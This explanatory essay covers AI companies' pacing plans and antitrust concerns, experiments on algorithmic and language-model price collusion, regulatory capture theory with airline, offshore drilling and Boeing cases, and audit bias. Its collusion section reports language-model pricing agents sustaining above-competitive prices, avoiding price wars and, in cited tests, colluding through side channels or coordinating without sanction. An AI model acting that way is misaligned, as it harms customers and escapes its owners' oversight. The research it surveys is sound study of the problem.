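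**Outsiders** could end up following limits they did not help set. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under a waiver. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state-owned China Daily, which compared the plan to a "club" that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Leaving out Chinese developers also weakens the safety argument for the plan, because those developers could continue their work while the members waited.

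**Inspection** depends on the evaluators, whom the companies choose. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies are giving evaluators less than the promised employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, which puts Accenture in much the same position as the boiler inspector. Even a fully independent evaluator would mainly check whether companies kept to their limits. Someone else would have to judge whether those limits were stricter than safety required, which would be possible only if the companies published them.

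In November Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Felstead had argued in June that a legal duty to stop would largely remove the antitrust problem. Such a duty would also give legislators, whom voters can replace, the final say over the limits, although the companies could still lobby over their wording.

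## Do AI agents collude without being told to?

The lysine producers held secret meetings, and RealPage's customers pooled their data. Pricing programs might reach the same result without doing either. Two shopkeepers could each buy a program, tell it to maximise profit, and see both shops' prices rise, although neither wanted a cartel.

Researchers disagree about what counts as "algorithmic collusion". Many use the term for any supracompetitive price, meaning one above what independent competition would produce. Joseph Harrington's stricter definition, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes, requires a scheme that rewards a firm for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting. The difference matters because programs can also charge high prices by mistake, without such a scheme.

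### Learning by trial and error

Most of this research builds on an experiment that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. In it, two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. Two independent firms, each charging the most profitable price given the other's, would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. The programs started without either figure.

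They used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms might have charged last period and a column for every price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

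Here *α* is the learning rate and *δ* is the discount factor. Suppose *α* is 0.1, *δ* is 0.95 and the old estimate is 500. If the program earns 34 and its best estimate for the next situation is 600, the new estimate is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × (34 + 570) = 510.4. The program tries many prices at random early on, and later mostly charges the price with the highest estimate.

Prices settled well above the competitive level. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reran the experiment and found that the programs captured 86% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

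Calvano's team then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), the other program cut its price too, and both then slowly raised their prices again. Such a response can make undercutting unprofitable. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns about 34 a period at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts to 1.66 earns about 41 for one period, a gain of 7. If both firms then charge the competitive price for just one period, the undercutting firm earns 22 instead of 34, so it loses 12 after gaining 7.

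A real shop is unlikely to set prices with Q-learning, which needs a long and costly learning period. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that firms commonly do so. A vendor could first train the program in a simulated market, as the experimenters did in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), but the program would then face rivals and customers unlike those it had learned from.

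### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues had detailed records of stations' prices, but no list of which stations had bought the software. They inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, by how much, or how quickly it responded to a competitor. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures jumped within a few weeks of each other.

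In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9% on average at adopting stations with nearby competitors, but did not rise at those without. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear. The version published in 2024 kept the central finding that margins in such pairs rose only if both stations adopted.

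Stations without competitors are the most useful comparison. If the software had raised margins only by judging demand better, those stations should have gained too, but they didn't. However, the method may have mistaken a new manager or pricing policy for new software. Stations also choose when to adopt the software, and they may do so when they expect margins to rise anyway. Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using adoption decisions across a station's whole brand, which depend less on conditions at any one station. Nobody outside the companies saw the programs, so the study can't show whether the programs punished price cuts.

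### Language models as pricing agents

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two of them in the market that Calvano's team had used. In each of 300 periods, each model received its cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. Because the models have no memory between calls, each also wrote notes on its plans and insights to read in the next period. The two models could not communicate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a machine.

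The researchers first tested five models with no competitor. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three trials, so they used it for the main experiment. They ran the market 21 times with each of two instructions. Both told the model that its top priority was the user's long-run profit. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and said that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

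Prices in the last 50 periods were above the competitive price of 1.47 under both instructions. With the undercutting instruction they averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit instruction they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues asked the model whether undercutting usually sells more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 under each instruction, so knowledge of this doesn't explain the difference in prices.

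In February 2026 they repeated the experiment using GPT-5.2 and the profit instruction. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a much more capable model still priced above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit instruction again led to higher prices than the undercutting one, and 76% of runs using it ended above the competitive price. But the average price under the undercutting instruction was below the competitive level. The finding that wording affects prices has therefore held up better than the claim that both instructions produce high prices.

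Fish and colleagues investigated avoiding price wars more closely than any other mechanism. They split GPT-4's written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and about 60% of those came from runs with the profit instruction.

A model's stated reasons may be unrelated to its choices, so the researchers also tested whether changing the written plans changed prices. They returned each run to an early period, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 4% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The written plans therefore affect prices, but the effect of inserting a price-war sentence was small, and such sentences were rare.

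Fish and colleagues also checked whether a firm's price followed its competitor's. Under the profit instruction, a 10-cent cut by the competitor was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the firm in the next period. They read this as a sign of reward and punishment, but it is weak evidence. Tran and Yu calculate that a firm trying only to maximise its current profit, not to punish its competitor, would follow a 10-cent cut with one of 3 to 4 cents.

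In the theory of repeated games, collusion is harder to sustain when firms value future profits less. Yet when Fish and colleagues added to the undercutting instruction that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the models mentioned price wars more often. The instruction didn't specify how much better, however, and a mild preference for early profit shouldn't prevent collusion in this market, where two firms can sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of only about 0.4.

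### When a high price is a mistake

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets with four firms, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. It used the cheapest models from four providers, at their minimum reasoning setting. In 4 of the 20 markets run entirely by Google's Gemini, all four agents started with a price of 3.00 and kept it there. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each firm was earning less than half the profit it would have made at the competitive price.

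In Lee's market, a firm that alone cut its price from 3.00 to 2.05 would have earned about 13 times as much. If the other three had then matched it, all four would still have earned about six times as much as before. They had no reason to fear a price war, so a cartel can't explain why the agents stayed stuck at 3.00, where every firm earned less than it would have at 2.05.

In 14 of the 20 markets run entirely by OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled. The average price across all 20 was 2.62, more than a cartel would have charged, yet the firms earned less than they would have under competition.

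Programs that experiment too little with other prices can also end up charging prices that look like collusion. Suppose a program tries a price of 1.60 twice, and both times its competitor charges 1.50. It records a low profit and never tries 1.60 again, even though that price would now win many customers. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Q-learning programs that keep experimenting enough show no collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that programs that learn only from prices they have charged can stay close to the monopoly price, while programs that also work out what other prices would have earned end up competing.

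Programs can keep prices high without any strategy for responding to a competitor. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard learning rule called UCB, which tracks only its own profit at each price. When two copies competed to sell identical goods, prices stayed near the maximum allowed. *Learning to Charge More* proves that firms using Q-learning, another learning rule, can also keep prices high without punishing competitors for cutting theirs, so a regulator who looks only for punishment would miss them.

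The cause of a high price affects how long it is likely to last. If sellers set the price too high by mistake, it can end as soon as one of them tries a lower price and sees its profit rise. A cartel can survive that experiment because the other firms make sure that the lower price is unprofitable.

### Does anyone punish a cheat?

Tran and Yu built a test for whether firms are colluding. They copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price for a period, and compare the result with the unchanged original. Both versions use the same random draws as far as possible, so any consistent difference comes from the cut. If the firms are colluding, the competitor should cut its price by more than a firm maximising only its current profit would, and the firm that was forced to cut should earn less overall than it does in the original.

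They also multiply all costs and values by ten, as if the currency had changed. A firm that understands its market should then charge ten times as much. Several language models stuck to numbers in their prompts instead, which suggests that their high prices came from a rule of thumb.

Calvano's programs passed the punishment test. One period after a program was forced to cut its price, its competitor cut by 1.3 times as much, and the program that cut first lost money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) saw a similar response in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* but interpret it differently. After testing programs that had stopped learning, they argue that the response deters only cuts that no profit-maximising firm would choose. They think prices stay high because the programs never try a profitable cut. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*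 (2023) notes that the trained programs can also punish a competitor for raising its price, which a cartel would have no reason to do. It therefore remains disputed whether even Calvano's programs colluded in the strict sense.

Tran and Yu tried nine language models in the pricing market without further training, and only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, by matching it in full. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Other models wrote about price wars but never started one. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, and their runs with GPT-5.2 were less than half as long as those of Fish and colleagues, so their results don't rule out punishment in the original experiment.

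Their clearest demonstration used small models they had trained themselves. Some had learned to price against an opponent that always copied their last price, and others against one that kept cheating. Paired with copies of themselves, both kinds charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish the two kinds of pair. In the first kind, when one firm cut its price by 10%, the other did not respond, and the firm that made the cut gained money. In the second, the other firm matched the cut, and the firm that made it lost money in four of nine training runs.

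### What breaks coordination

Sellers in a real market won't all use the same model with the same instruction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced one difference between agents at a time, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon charged 22% more than the competitive price. The premium fell to 10% when one of them maximised only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had access to less of its competitor's price history. The theory of repeated games predicts both declines.

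Prices also depended on the number of sellers. Three patient agents charged 36% above the competitive price, four charged 11% above it and five charged 3%. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, prices were 2% to 8% above the competitive level. But pairing a large model with a smaller version of itself hardly reduced the premium, because the large one set a high price and the small one followed.

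In Lee's experiment, markets where firms used models from different providers were not significantly less profitable overall than markets where every firm used the same model, but results varied widely between mixes. When every firm used Anthropic's Claude, profits were 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. The figure was 92% when two firms used Claude and two used Gemini, and 2% when four firms each used a different provider's model. Most of the differences between particular mixes are uncertain, because Lee made many comparisons with only 20 runs each.

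Gemini firms tended to settle at the highest price and earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek firms that charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini firms cut their price only 22% of the time just after a competitor undercut them. This looks more like a price leader tolerating its followers than a cartel enforcing an agreed price.

How a seller connects a model to its shop can matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues studied a market for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary and, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices and a probability for each. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another.

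| Study | Design | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Two firms, similar products | Q-learning programs | High prices; a forced cut drew a cut in reply |
| Fish and colleagues | Same market, two instructions | GPT-4, later GPT-5.2 | High prices; wording changed how high |
| Garra | Repeat of the GPT-4 experiment | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Same effect of wording, lower prices |
| Keppo and colleagues | Two to five firms that differ in one respect | Mainly DeepSeek-R1 | Differences in patience or information weakened coordination; model size did not |
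| Lee | Four firms, 11 mixes of models | Cheap Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models | From near-competitive to near-monopoly profit, depending on the mix |
| Tran and Yu | Forced price cuts in copied markets | Q-learning programs, small trained models, language models | Q-learning programs punished; most language models did not |
| Bichler and colleagues | Two firms, identical goods | Language models and standard learning rules | The set-up decided whether prices stayed high |

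### From simulated markets to real ones

Some airlines, including Delta, already use generative AI to help set fares, but Keppo and colleagues say these uses are too recent to have produced much public data. For now, the evidence on language models comes from simulations, and we can't easily tell which of them most resembles a real market.

Customers in the simulations can choose to buy nothing. In Lee's market, about 2% do so at the competitive price and 24% at the monopoly price. But the simulations leave out new sellers, who could enter when prices are high and undercut the existing firms. They also keep costs fixed, and most involve only two firms. These simplifications probably make high prices easier to sustain than they would be in an ordinary shop's market. The experiments are much closer to a market with two petrol stations on a remote road.

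Sellers also choose their software, and they may not choose the kind that keeps prices high. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profit instruction and the other the undercutting instruction, the undercutting firm earned more. A seller who noticed this would have a reason to switch, just as a cartel member has a reason to cheat. But many small shops may use the same popular assistant with its standard settings, which would make the market more like the uniform ones in the laboratory.

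Real agents may also be able to communicate, which most of these experiments prevented. Fish and colleagues point to a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which language models communicated through other channels to collude. Agents have also coordinated in unsanctioned ways outside markets, as METR, another evaluation group, reported in August 2026. An owner can restrict messages between agents, but customers usually need to see prices, so other sellers' programs can see them too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tried outside enforcement in a simulated market in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*.

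The law is a weaker deterrent to collusion by AI agents than it was to the lysine producers. US courts look for an agreement, and *Learning to Charge More* notes that high prices are generally lawful if firms reach them without communicating, whether people or programs set them. A shopkeeper may not even know that their pricing program is colluding. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no and called that illegal and unethical. A senior Justice Department official warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a prosecutor would still have to show an agreement between programs that had only watched one another's prices.

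## How does a regulator come to serve the industry it regulates?

Laws against collusion, like rules about boilers, air fares and oil wells, work only if officials enforce them. Regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own ends, can undermine any of these rules. The boiler inspector gradually became lenient because the chemical works paid her fee. Most regulators are publicly funded and oversee many firms at once, so their leniency needs another explanation.

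### Five firms against ten million households

Suppose a limit on sugar imports costs each of ten million households $5 a year and earns each of five sugar producers $10 million. The households lose a total of $50 million and the producers gain the same. A producer that spends $2 million a year defending the limit still gains $8 million, even if the other four contribute nothing. Half an hour spent reading about sugar policy probably uses up more than $5 worth of a household's time.

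The households would win easily if they acted together, since ten cents from each would pay for a $1 million campaign. But a household that gives nothing gets the same cheap sugar if the campaign succeeds, so each has a reason to let others pay. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and concluded that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones.

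George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied Olson's conclusion to regulation, as ProMarket (2021) explains. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he claimed that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In return, the industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes enemies of ten rich groups. He can't rely on voters to support him for refusing, because few of them will have noticed any one of the favours.

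Stigler also explained why an industry might seek rules rather than cash. US limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the treasury. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refiners, who would have claimed a share of it. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out.

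Stigler's evidence from trucking was suggestive. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. States where the average rail haul was longer, so that trucks threatened the railways less, allowed heavier trucks. So did states with more farm trucks and better roads. These three factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the public could explain the link with good roads, which heavy trucks damage less, but it hardly explains the rule about stations. Stigler's test on occupational licensing gave weaker results, with over half of his estimates statistically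 insignificant.

### Regulators also need votes

Stigler's account does not easily explain why industries sometimes lose. Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, offered a correction in 1976. In his model, as Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* describes it, regulators try to maximise political support, which comes from consumers as well as producers, so they have to balance the interests of both.

In a simplified version, a product costs $20 to make, and buyers take 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price. Competition would bring the price down to $20. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and make a profit of $1,600. Cutting the price from $60 to $59 costs the industry only $1, because extra sales almost make up for the lower price, but buyers gain about $40. Even a regulator who strongly favoured the industry would make that cut. If she counts each dollar of profit as heavily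 as *w* dollars in buyers' pockets, her best price is

price = (120*w* − 100) ÷ (2*w* − 1).

She sets the competitive price of $20 when *w* is 1 and $52 when *w* is 3. She would set $60 only if she gave buyers' interests no weight.

Peltzman later pointed out that rules that protect the public can also protect large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the fixed costs of complying drove out many smaller banks. A rule can therefore help the biggest firms even if they never asked for it.

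### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

Stigler and Peltzman say little about what the regulator knows. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in 1991. In a simplified version of their model, a water company's costs are either $80 million or $100 million a year, and only the company knows which. The legislature lets it charge enough to cover $100 million unless someone proves that its costs are lower. A low-cost company therefore keeps an extra $20 million a year until someone does.

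The regulator sometimes finds the proof in her audit. She can't forge evidence, but she can hide what she finds and report that the audit was inconclusive. The company would pay her up to $20 million to hide it.

A legislature that expects such bribes can reward the regulator for producing proof. If hiding a bribe wastes half its value, $20 million from the company is worth $10 million to her, and a reward slightly above that will persuade her to produce the proof instead. The legislature can also reduce the amount at stake. If the company may keep only $5 million of any saving, it will never pay more than $5 million for silence. But it has less reason to cut its costs, so this protection against capture makes the water more expensive to supply.

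In the model, capture can be hard to see because an honest regulator's audits are sometimes inconclusive too. The model doesn't show how often this happens. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that Laffont and Tirole's later book on regulation did not test the theory against data.

### Influence without a bribe

Explicit bribery of US regulators is probably rare, as Moss and Carpenter argue in the book's *Conclusion*. An industry can influence regulators in other ways.

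**The revolving door** is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. The usual worry, as Shapiro (2012) describes it in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, is that officials who hope for a job in the industry will go easy on their future employers. But an ambitious official might instead be tough, to show employers how good she is.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in a 2012 article that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year for the typical one, when that senator left the Senate. The fall was sudden and lasting. A senator's departure does not change what a lobbyist knows about tax law, so clients must have been paying largely for the connection. The finding indicates what clients thought access was worth, but not whether access changed any law, and it concerns senators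 rather than regulators.

Ed deHaan and colleagues found, by contrast, that the prospect of a private job on balance went with tougher enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Their 2015 study followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. It measured toughness by the share of losses recovered and by whether the chief executive was a defendant or criminal proceedings followed. The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who tried to please a future employer by advising against a case.

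Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a more worrying pattern among US patent examiners, who granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The last two findings are compatible, because a firm that defends companies in court wants a lawyer who knows how to win, while a patent firm benefits immediately from each application an examiner approves. The revolving door probably does the most harm where being lenient is the best way to impress a future employer.

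**A shared outlook** can have the same effect on officials who never plan to leave. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek abolition of the railway regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter proves only that a lawyer with a stake in the matter expected capture.

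James Kwak, a legal scholar, describes three mechanisms of what he calls cultural capture, which Wallach lists in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book. Regulators may come to see themselves as members of the same group as the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, or want to avoid conflict with people they meet every week. A bank supervisor with a desk inside the bank is exposed to all three. Luigi Zingales, an economist, extends the concern about capture to academic economists, whose advice regulators use and who often need companies' data for their research.

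In *Corralling Capture*, Engstrom objects that cultural capture looks much like persuasion. Regulators may agree with banks because the banks have the better argument. One way to distinguish the two would be to check whether regulators change their minds when the evidence changes, or find the same argument equally convincing when a tenants' group makes it.

**Sheer volume** of information can also lead a regulator to serve the industry. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, called this information capture in 2010. A US agency that proposes a rule must invite comments and respond to every significant one, or a court may strike the rule down. A company can send as much as it likes. Each extra technical report costs a large firm little, but the agency must read it, and so must any small charity that wants to take part.

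Wagner and two colleagues then examined about 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent 81% of the comments. Public interest groups sent 4%, and none on more than half of the rules. The imbalance doesn't prove that the rules were too weak, since the companies that run the factories have the most to report about them. Using a mathematical model, the political scientist Nolan McCarty similarly finds that when a subject is so complex that only the firms understand it, rules that favour them may still serve the public better than a ban or no rules. Wallach doubts the model's assumption that firms fully understand the harm they cause.

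### What would prove capture?

Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for three kinds of evidence:

1. A definition of the public interest in the case, clear enough that someone could show it to be wrong.
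2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Intent and action by the industry that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift.

A 1927 decision about radio shows why the last of these matters. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later economists took this as a classic case of capture because existing stations gained from having fewer competitors. When Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the records, they found that listeners, engineers and radio manufacturers had also opposed the expansion, partly because it could make existing sets obsolete. Broadcasters were split, and some were the expansion's strongest supporters.

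Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful to the public than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. Suppose a safety rule has benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million. If capture reduces the benefits by $25 million, the public still gains $15 million, so the capture is weak. If it reduces them by $50 million, the public loses $10 million, so the capture is strong. Weak capture can still do a lot of harm, because an industry can remove much of the benefit of a very valuable rule and still leave it better than no rule.

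Daniel Carpenter and David Moss suspect that strong capture is rare. They also think that firms now try to weaken rules more often than they try to keep out newcomers. They call it corrosive capture when firms succeed in weakening the rules. In that case, abolishing the regulator would give the industry what it wanted.

### Three cases

The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between US states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler pointed out that it had not let in a single new long-distance airline since its creation in 1938. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which the Board did not control because it stayed within California, cost $18.75. A slightly longer flight from Boston to Washington cost $41.67. California's better weather and busier routes can't easily account for such a large gap.

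Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closest to meeting their standard, but that proof of the airlines' role is still missing. The airlines also didn't grow especially rich. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights and better meals, and the cost of flying half-empty planes used up much of the extra revenue.

The way the Board ended is also hard to explain with Stigler's theory, because an industry that controlled its regulator should have been able to prevent deregulation. From 1977 the Board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, worked to remove its controls. Most large airlines objected, but Congress passed a deregulation law in 1978 and the Board closed at the end of 1984. Wallach cites a 1985 book by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, which found that the heads of several such commissions had come to agree that their agencies had been captured and begun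 the reforms themselves, while their industries put up surprisingly little resistance. Peltzman replied in 1989 that the airlines had less to defend by the time of deregulation, because competition on service had eroded their gains.

**The Minerals Management Service** leased the US seabed for oil drilling, collected the royalties and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in US history. Shapiro treats the agency as a clear case of capture. It had to promote drilling as well as regulate its safety, and strict safety rules would have slowed drilling. Investigators found that staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

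Christopher Carrigan, who studies regulation, doesn't dispute the misconduct but doubts that it explains the agency's priorities. According to Moss and Carpenter, he shows that voters and elected legislators also pushed it to favour production. The agency had broad public support when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been closed to drilling. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer make a related point about mine safety, where enforcement changes with the party in power. Weaker enforcement under a government that voters chose for being friendly to business is not the same as capture by the industry.

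Carrigan's argument explains the amount of drilling better than its safety, because people who wanted more oil had not asked for weaker protection against blowouts. There is also some evidence of industry action. In 2009 the agency proposed requiring companies to adopt formal safety plans, which had been voluntary. BP, which was leasing the rig when it exploded, wrote to object that the voluntary approach was working. The rule was still unfinished at the time of the explosion. This evidence comes close to satisfying all three tests, although nobody has shown that the objections delayed the rule or that the rule would have prevented the disaster.

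The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether much of **Boeing's 737 MAX** met safety rules, while Boeing paid and managed them. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. MCAS was central to the crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

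Some of the evidence suggests that Boeing deceived the FAA rather than captured it. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. They therefore could not have concealed the change, as the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model conceals what it learns. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled those officials, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.

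Deception can't explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying between the crashes. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency apparently trusted that a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing rewrote the software.

Defenders of delegation say that the FAA could not do all the checking itself. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that this would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the system sound in 2020. The safety record was also strong, with only one passenger killed in an accident on a US airline in the nine years before the first MAX crash. But the industry had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress granted it in a law passed weeks before that crash. If this was capture, it was probably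 the weak kind, because US flying is unlikely to have been safer without a regulator.

### Is the standard too strict?

Wallach objects that hardly any case can meet Carpenter and Moss's standard without controversy, as they partly admit in a footnote about the Civil Aeronautics Board. He adds that some chapters of their book ignore the standard. One chapter infers capture at the Department of Transportation because businesses were heavily and successfully involved in writing rules, without defining the public interest or asking whether the businesses simply had good arguments. He suspects that the word "capture" survives because it is useful in politics, where a critic who calls an agency captured no longer has to explain what is wrong with its policy.

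Most US safety laws require as much protection as is reasonable, while companies usually want less, so Shapiro would presume capture when an agency keeps choosing the policy companies prefer. The agency could rebut this by showing that it had good reasons. This test is easier to apply, but it would sometimes treat an agency as captured when it had only followed sound advice.

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the law as the measure of the public interest, so that capture means a departure from what the legislature intended. This works well when the law is sound, but it misses cases where the industry got what it wanted from the legislature, as the aircraft makers did in 2018.

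The standard of proof for capture should depend on what action would follow. Abolishing an agency is drastic enough to require all three of Carpenter and Moss's proofs, while Shapiro's presumption is enough to justify an audit.

Engstrom finds little solid evidence that industries capture agencies through money and jobs, and notes that concentrated interests often lose. But many studies look at how agencies write rules, so they may miss capture elsewhere. Rule-writing is the most public part of an agency's work, because the agency must announce a proposed rule and let opponents respond. Engstrom thinks the risk of capture is greatest when an official settles a single dispute or decides not to pursue a company. These decisions face much less scrutiny, and US courts generally will not review a decision to take no action.

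## When is uneven enforcement of the law a sign of bias?

An agency that decides not to pursue a company leaves little public record, so outsiders usually judge enforcement by the penalties they can see. But the same penalties can result from even or uneven enforcement, depending on how many firms broke the rules. Suppose an agency inspects 100 large firms and 100 small ones, and fines 5 of the large firms and 20 of the small. If only those firms broke the rules, the agency fined every offender in both groups. If 20 firms in each group broke them, it fined every small offender but let 15 of the 20 large ones go.

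The number of penalties each group receives doesn't alone show whether enforcement is biased, even when the numbers are equal. An agency that fines 10 large firms and 10 small ones is biased in favour of the large firms if 40 large firms and only 10 small ones broke the rules.

To detect enforcement bias, researchers need to know how often each group breaks the rule. Usually nobody knows, because agencies find violations mainly where they look for them.

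### Working around the missing number

If an agency inspects 500 large firms chosen at random and finds violations at 100, it can estimate that about 20% of large firms break the rules, give or take 3.5 percentage points. But this estimate leaves out violations that inspectors don't recognise. A worker who invents a deduction is easier to catch than an investor who hides income behind a chain of foreign companies, so random audits can make lenient treatment of the rich look fair.

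An outcome test compares how often an agency's ordinary inspections find violations in different groups of firms. If inspections find violations at 80% of large firms and 40% of small ones, officials may be requiring stronger suspicion before they inspect a large firm. But the same gap can arise when officials apply one standard to both. Suppose they inspect every firm with at least a 30% chance of a violation. If the small firms above that threshold all have a 40% chance and the large ones an 80% chance, inspections will produce the same results. A sound test therefore has to compare firms that barely met the standard for inspection, which are hard for outsiders to identify.

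Researchers can also follow firms whose political connections suddenly change. If a senator who oversees the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) narrowly loses an election, the firms that backed her lose that connection, but their past accounts stay the same. If the SEC then gets tougher on those accounts, the firms' conduct is unlikely to explain the change. Jennings, Kartapanis and Yu (2021), in *Do Political Connections Induce More or Less Opportunistic Financial Reporting?*, used close elections of this kind to study how connections affect firms' accounts. That effect complicates the test, because managers who feel protected may start to cheat more.

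### Who gets a tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small sample of taxpayers at random for research. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined nearly 72,000 of these random audits with data on about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record race, so the study inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. It estimated that Black taxpayers were audited at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

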